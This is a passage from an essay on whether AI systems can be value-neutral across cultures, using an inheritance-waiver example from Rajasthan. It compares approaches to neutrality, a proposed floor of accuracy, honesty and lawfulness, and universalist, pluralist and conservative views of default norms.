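| Custom prevails, and he pays the costs | 80 | 0 | 90 to him, 10 to her |
| The statute prevails, and they share the costs | 40 | 40 | 50 each |

Both settlements are voluntary, and both leave each sibling better off than a fight would. They differ only because their fallbacks differ. A negotiation over standards for AI also has a fallback, perhaps whatever the developer's model already does, and the people who like that fallback have little to lose by holding out.

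Kazeev and Phan object that if the parties hold harmful values, a fair procedure may endorse those values. All-male village representatives could negotiate in good faith and agree that sisters should sign. Organizers could insist on seats for women, but that would be a moral decision made before the talks began. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), citing formal models of alignment with many people, adds that no single objective can satisfy all of them. Some people will therefore have to live with standards they argued against.

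### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that full neutrality is impossible, but they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight ways to approximate it. They were writing about political questions, but the techniques also apply when the sister asks whether she has to sign.

| Technique | What the sister would get | Main drawback |
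|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | She does not learn her rights |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as what a waiver is | Her question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view of the custom | Someone decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An answer with its slant labelled | A labelled slant can still persuade her |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as any other user | It may ignore which law covers her family |
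| Reflective neutrality | An answer that mirrors her own views | Her brother gets his own views back too |
| System transparency | Published information on the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias can still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice among systems with different leanings | The systems may contradict one another |

Two of these approximations are opposites, since uniform neutrality ignores who is asking and reflective neutrality adapts to that person. Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and a developer has to decide which of these matters most. A compromise between two norms would not make the default neutral. With one brother and one sister, equal division gives the sister half and the custom gives her nothing, so a default of one quarter would be a third position, perhaps one that neither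 sibling supports.

Even so, a system that gives both siblings the same accurate account of the law is less partial than one that gives it only to the brother. Fisher and colleagues also propose a label, like those on food, that would list a model's political leanings, with separate versions for different countries. A similar label for norms could show which countries' opinions a default resembles, as Pourdavood's survey of Claude did.

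### Many systems with different reference points

If several developers chose different reference points, no single company would set the norms for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect many AI systems to serve different purposes. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a varied press, in which each newspaper has a slant but readers can consult several. They found that AI models did not yet offer this variety, because most models available at the time leaned liberal.

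The comparison with newspapers works for advice but much less well for actions that affect other people. A brother who wants a waiver will choose the system that defers to custom, and his sister will have to deal with the deed it drafts. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so letting people choose among systems would often give each side an advocate. That might help the sister if she had her own agent. But while communities can coexist without agreeing on values, they need shared rules for their dealings with each other. If the two agents disagreed about who owned the land, a court or land office would still need one rule for both siblings.

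### Kazeev and Phan's floor

The remaining reply is to admit that the choice is a moral stance and defend it, as Kazeev and Phan do. They argue that when a harmful norm has wide support, a system must either go along with it or override it, and has no neutral option. They want developers to say openly which norms they will override.

Their proposal makes competence the objective, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, and the system may not trade them for better results. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even to get a patient to take it. If no helpful answer satisfies all the constraints, the system declines.

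Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt its language, date formats and dietary assumptions to the user's setting. They also want it to adapt its advice on real trade-offs, such as family duty against individual ambition, where no external test shows that one side is right and a system can serve either side without breaking a constraint. By this standard, a system could help a willing and informed sister sign away her land, but it could not tell her that the law requires her to sign.

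Kazeev and Phan anticipate the charge that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but argue that a standard's origin matters less than what one checks it against. One checks accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether officials apply rules predictably. None of these checks involves asking what a population prefers. They add that almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information and predictable rules.

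This answer is convincing for accuracy. Europeans learned their numerals from Indian and Arab mathematicians, but arithmetic is true everywhere. The answer is less convincing for honesty. A test can show whether a statement is honest, but not whether honesty should outrank kindness. Families in many countries hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandparent because they think kindness matters more. The answer works least well for lawfulness. We can measure how predictably officials enforce a law, but that does not explain why anyone should obey the law if it is unjust.

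The floor also seems too weak to prevent everything that Kazeev and Phan want it to prevent. They want it to keep AI from endorsing domestic violence, yet the law in many countries lets parents hit their children. An accurate and honest system there would report the evidence that hitting harms children. To conclude that parents should not do it, the system also needs the moral premise that the harm outweighs a parent's authority. Most people would accept that premise, but it isn't part of accuracy, honesty or lawfulness.

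### Not neutral does not mean not justified

The regress argument shows that the choice of a reference point rests on a moral judgement, but not that all such judgements are equally good. A hospital that treats the most urgent patients first is not neutral, since someone might think that children or taxpayers should go first. But the hospital can defend this rule better than it could defend treating the richest patients first.

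A critic who argues that a choice is unjustified because it isn't neutral must also assume that only neutral choices can be justified. That assumption is itself a contested moral claim, so by its own standard nobody could justify it. But developers can't use the regress argument as an excuse either. If every default is a stance, a developer that sets one owes reasons to the people the default affects, and "we had to choose something" is not a reason for choosing this default over another. That answer is good enough for date formats, where having some convention matters more than which one it is, but not for land.

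### Universalists, pluralists and conservatives

A universalist thinks that some moral claims hold everywhere and that AI should respect them everywhere. She can argue that if neutrality is impossible, a developer has no excuse for passing over the best moral view it can find. The sister in Rajasthan needs security as much as a sister in Stockholm does, and her birthplace doesn't change what she deserves. Deferring to local norms often means deferring to whoever had the power to make them. But the developer may be wrong, and a universal default would then repeat the mistake in every country.

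Pluralists reply that people can reasonably organize their lives in more than one way. A family that pools its land and supports its members in old age may offer a daughter something that an individual title does not. Even if outsiders are right that she would do better with the title, a company she cannot vote out has a weak claim to decide for her family. But pluralists still have to say which ways of life are reasonable and who speaks for the family, and both answers involve moral judgements.

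The conservative loses very little by giving up the claim to neutrality, because the case for a presumption in favor of existing norms never depended on it. Nobody can justify every norm from scratch, and people have built their lives around the norms they have. A developer with little local knowledge and very many users has more reason for caution than a village reformer, who will at least see the results. This argument is strongest as a limit on the developer's own power. It still needs a baseline, and a conservative who picks *haq tyag* over the 2005 Act has to explain why a presumption for existing norms should protect *haq tyag* rather than the Act.

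All three could accept the rule that the system waits for the sister's consent. The universalist would accept it because the share is hers, the pluralist because members of a community may dissent from it, and the conservative because a registered deed is hard to undo. They would disagree about a Muslim family in Jodhpur that asks for a division under its own personal law, which gives each daughter half a son's share. The conservative would have the system draft it, since the law is settled and the family has planned around it. The pluralist would too, if the daughters could get independent advice. A universalist who thinks equal inheritance is a right would want the system to refuse, or at least to ask the family why the daughters should get less.
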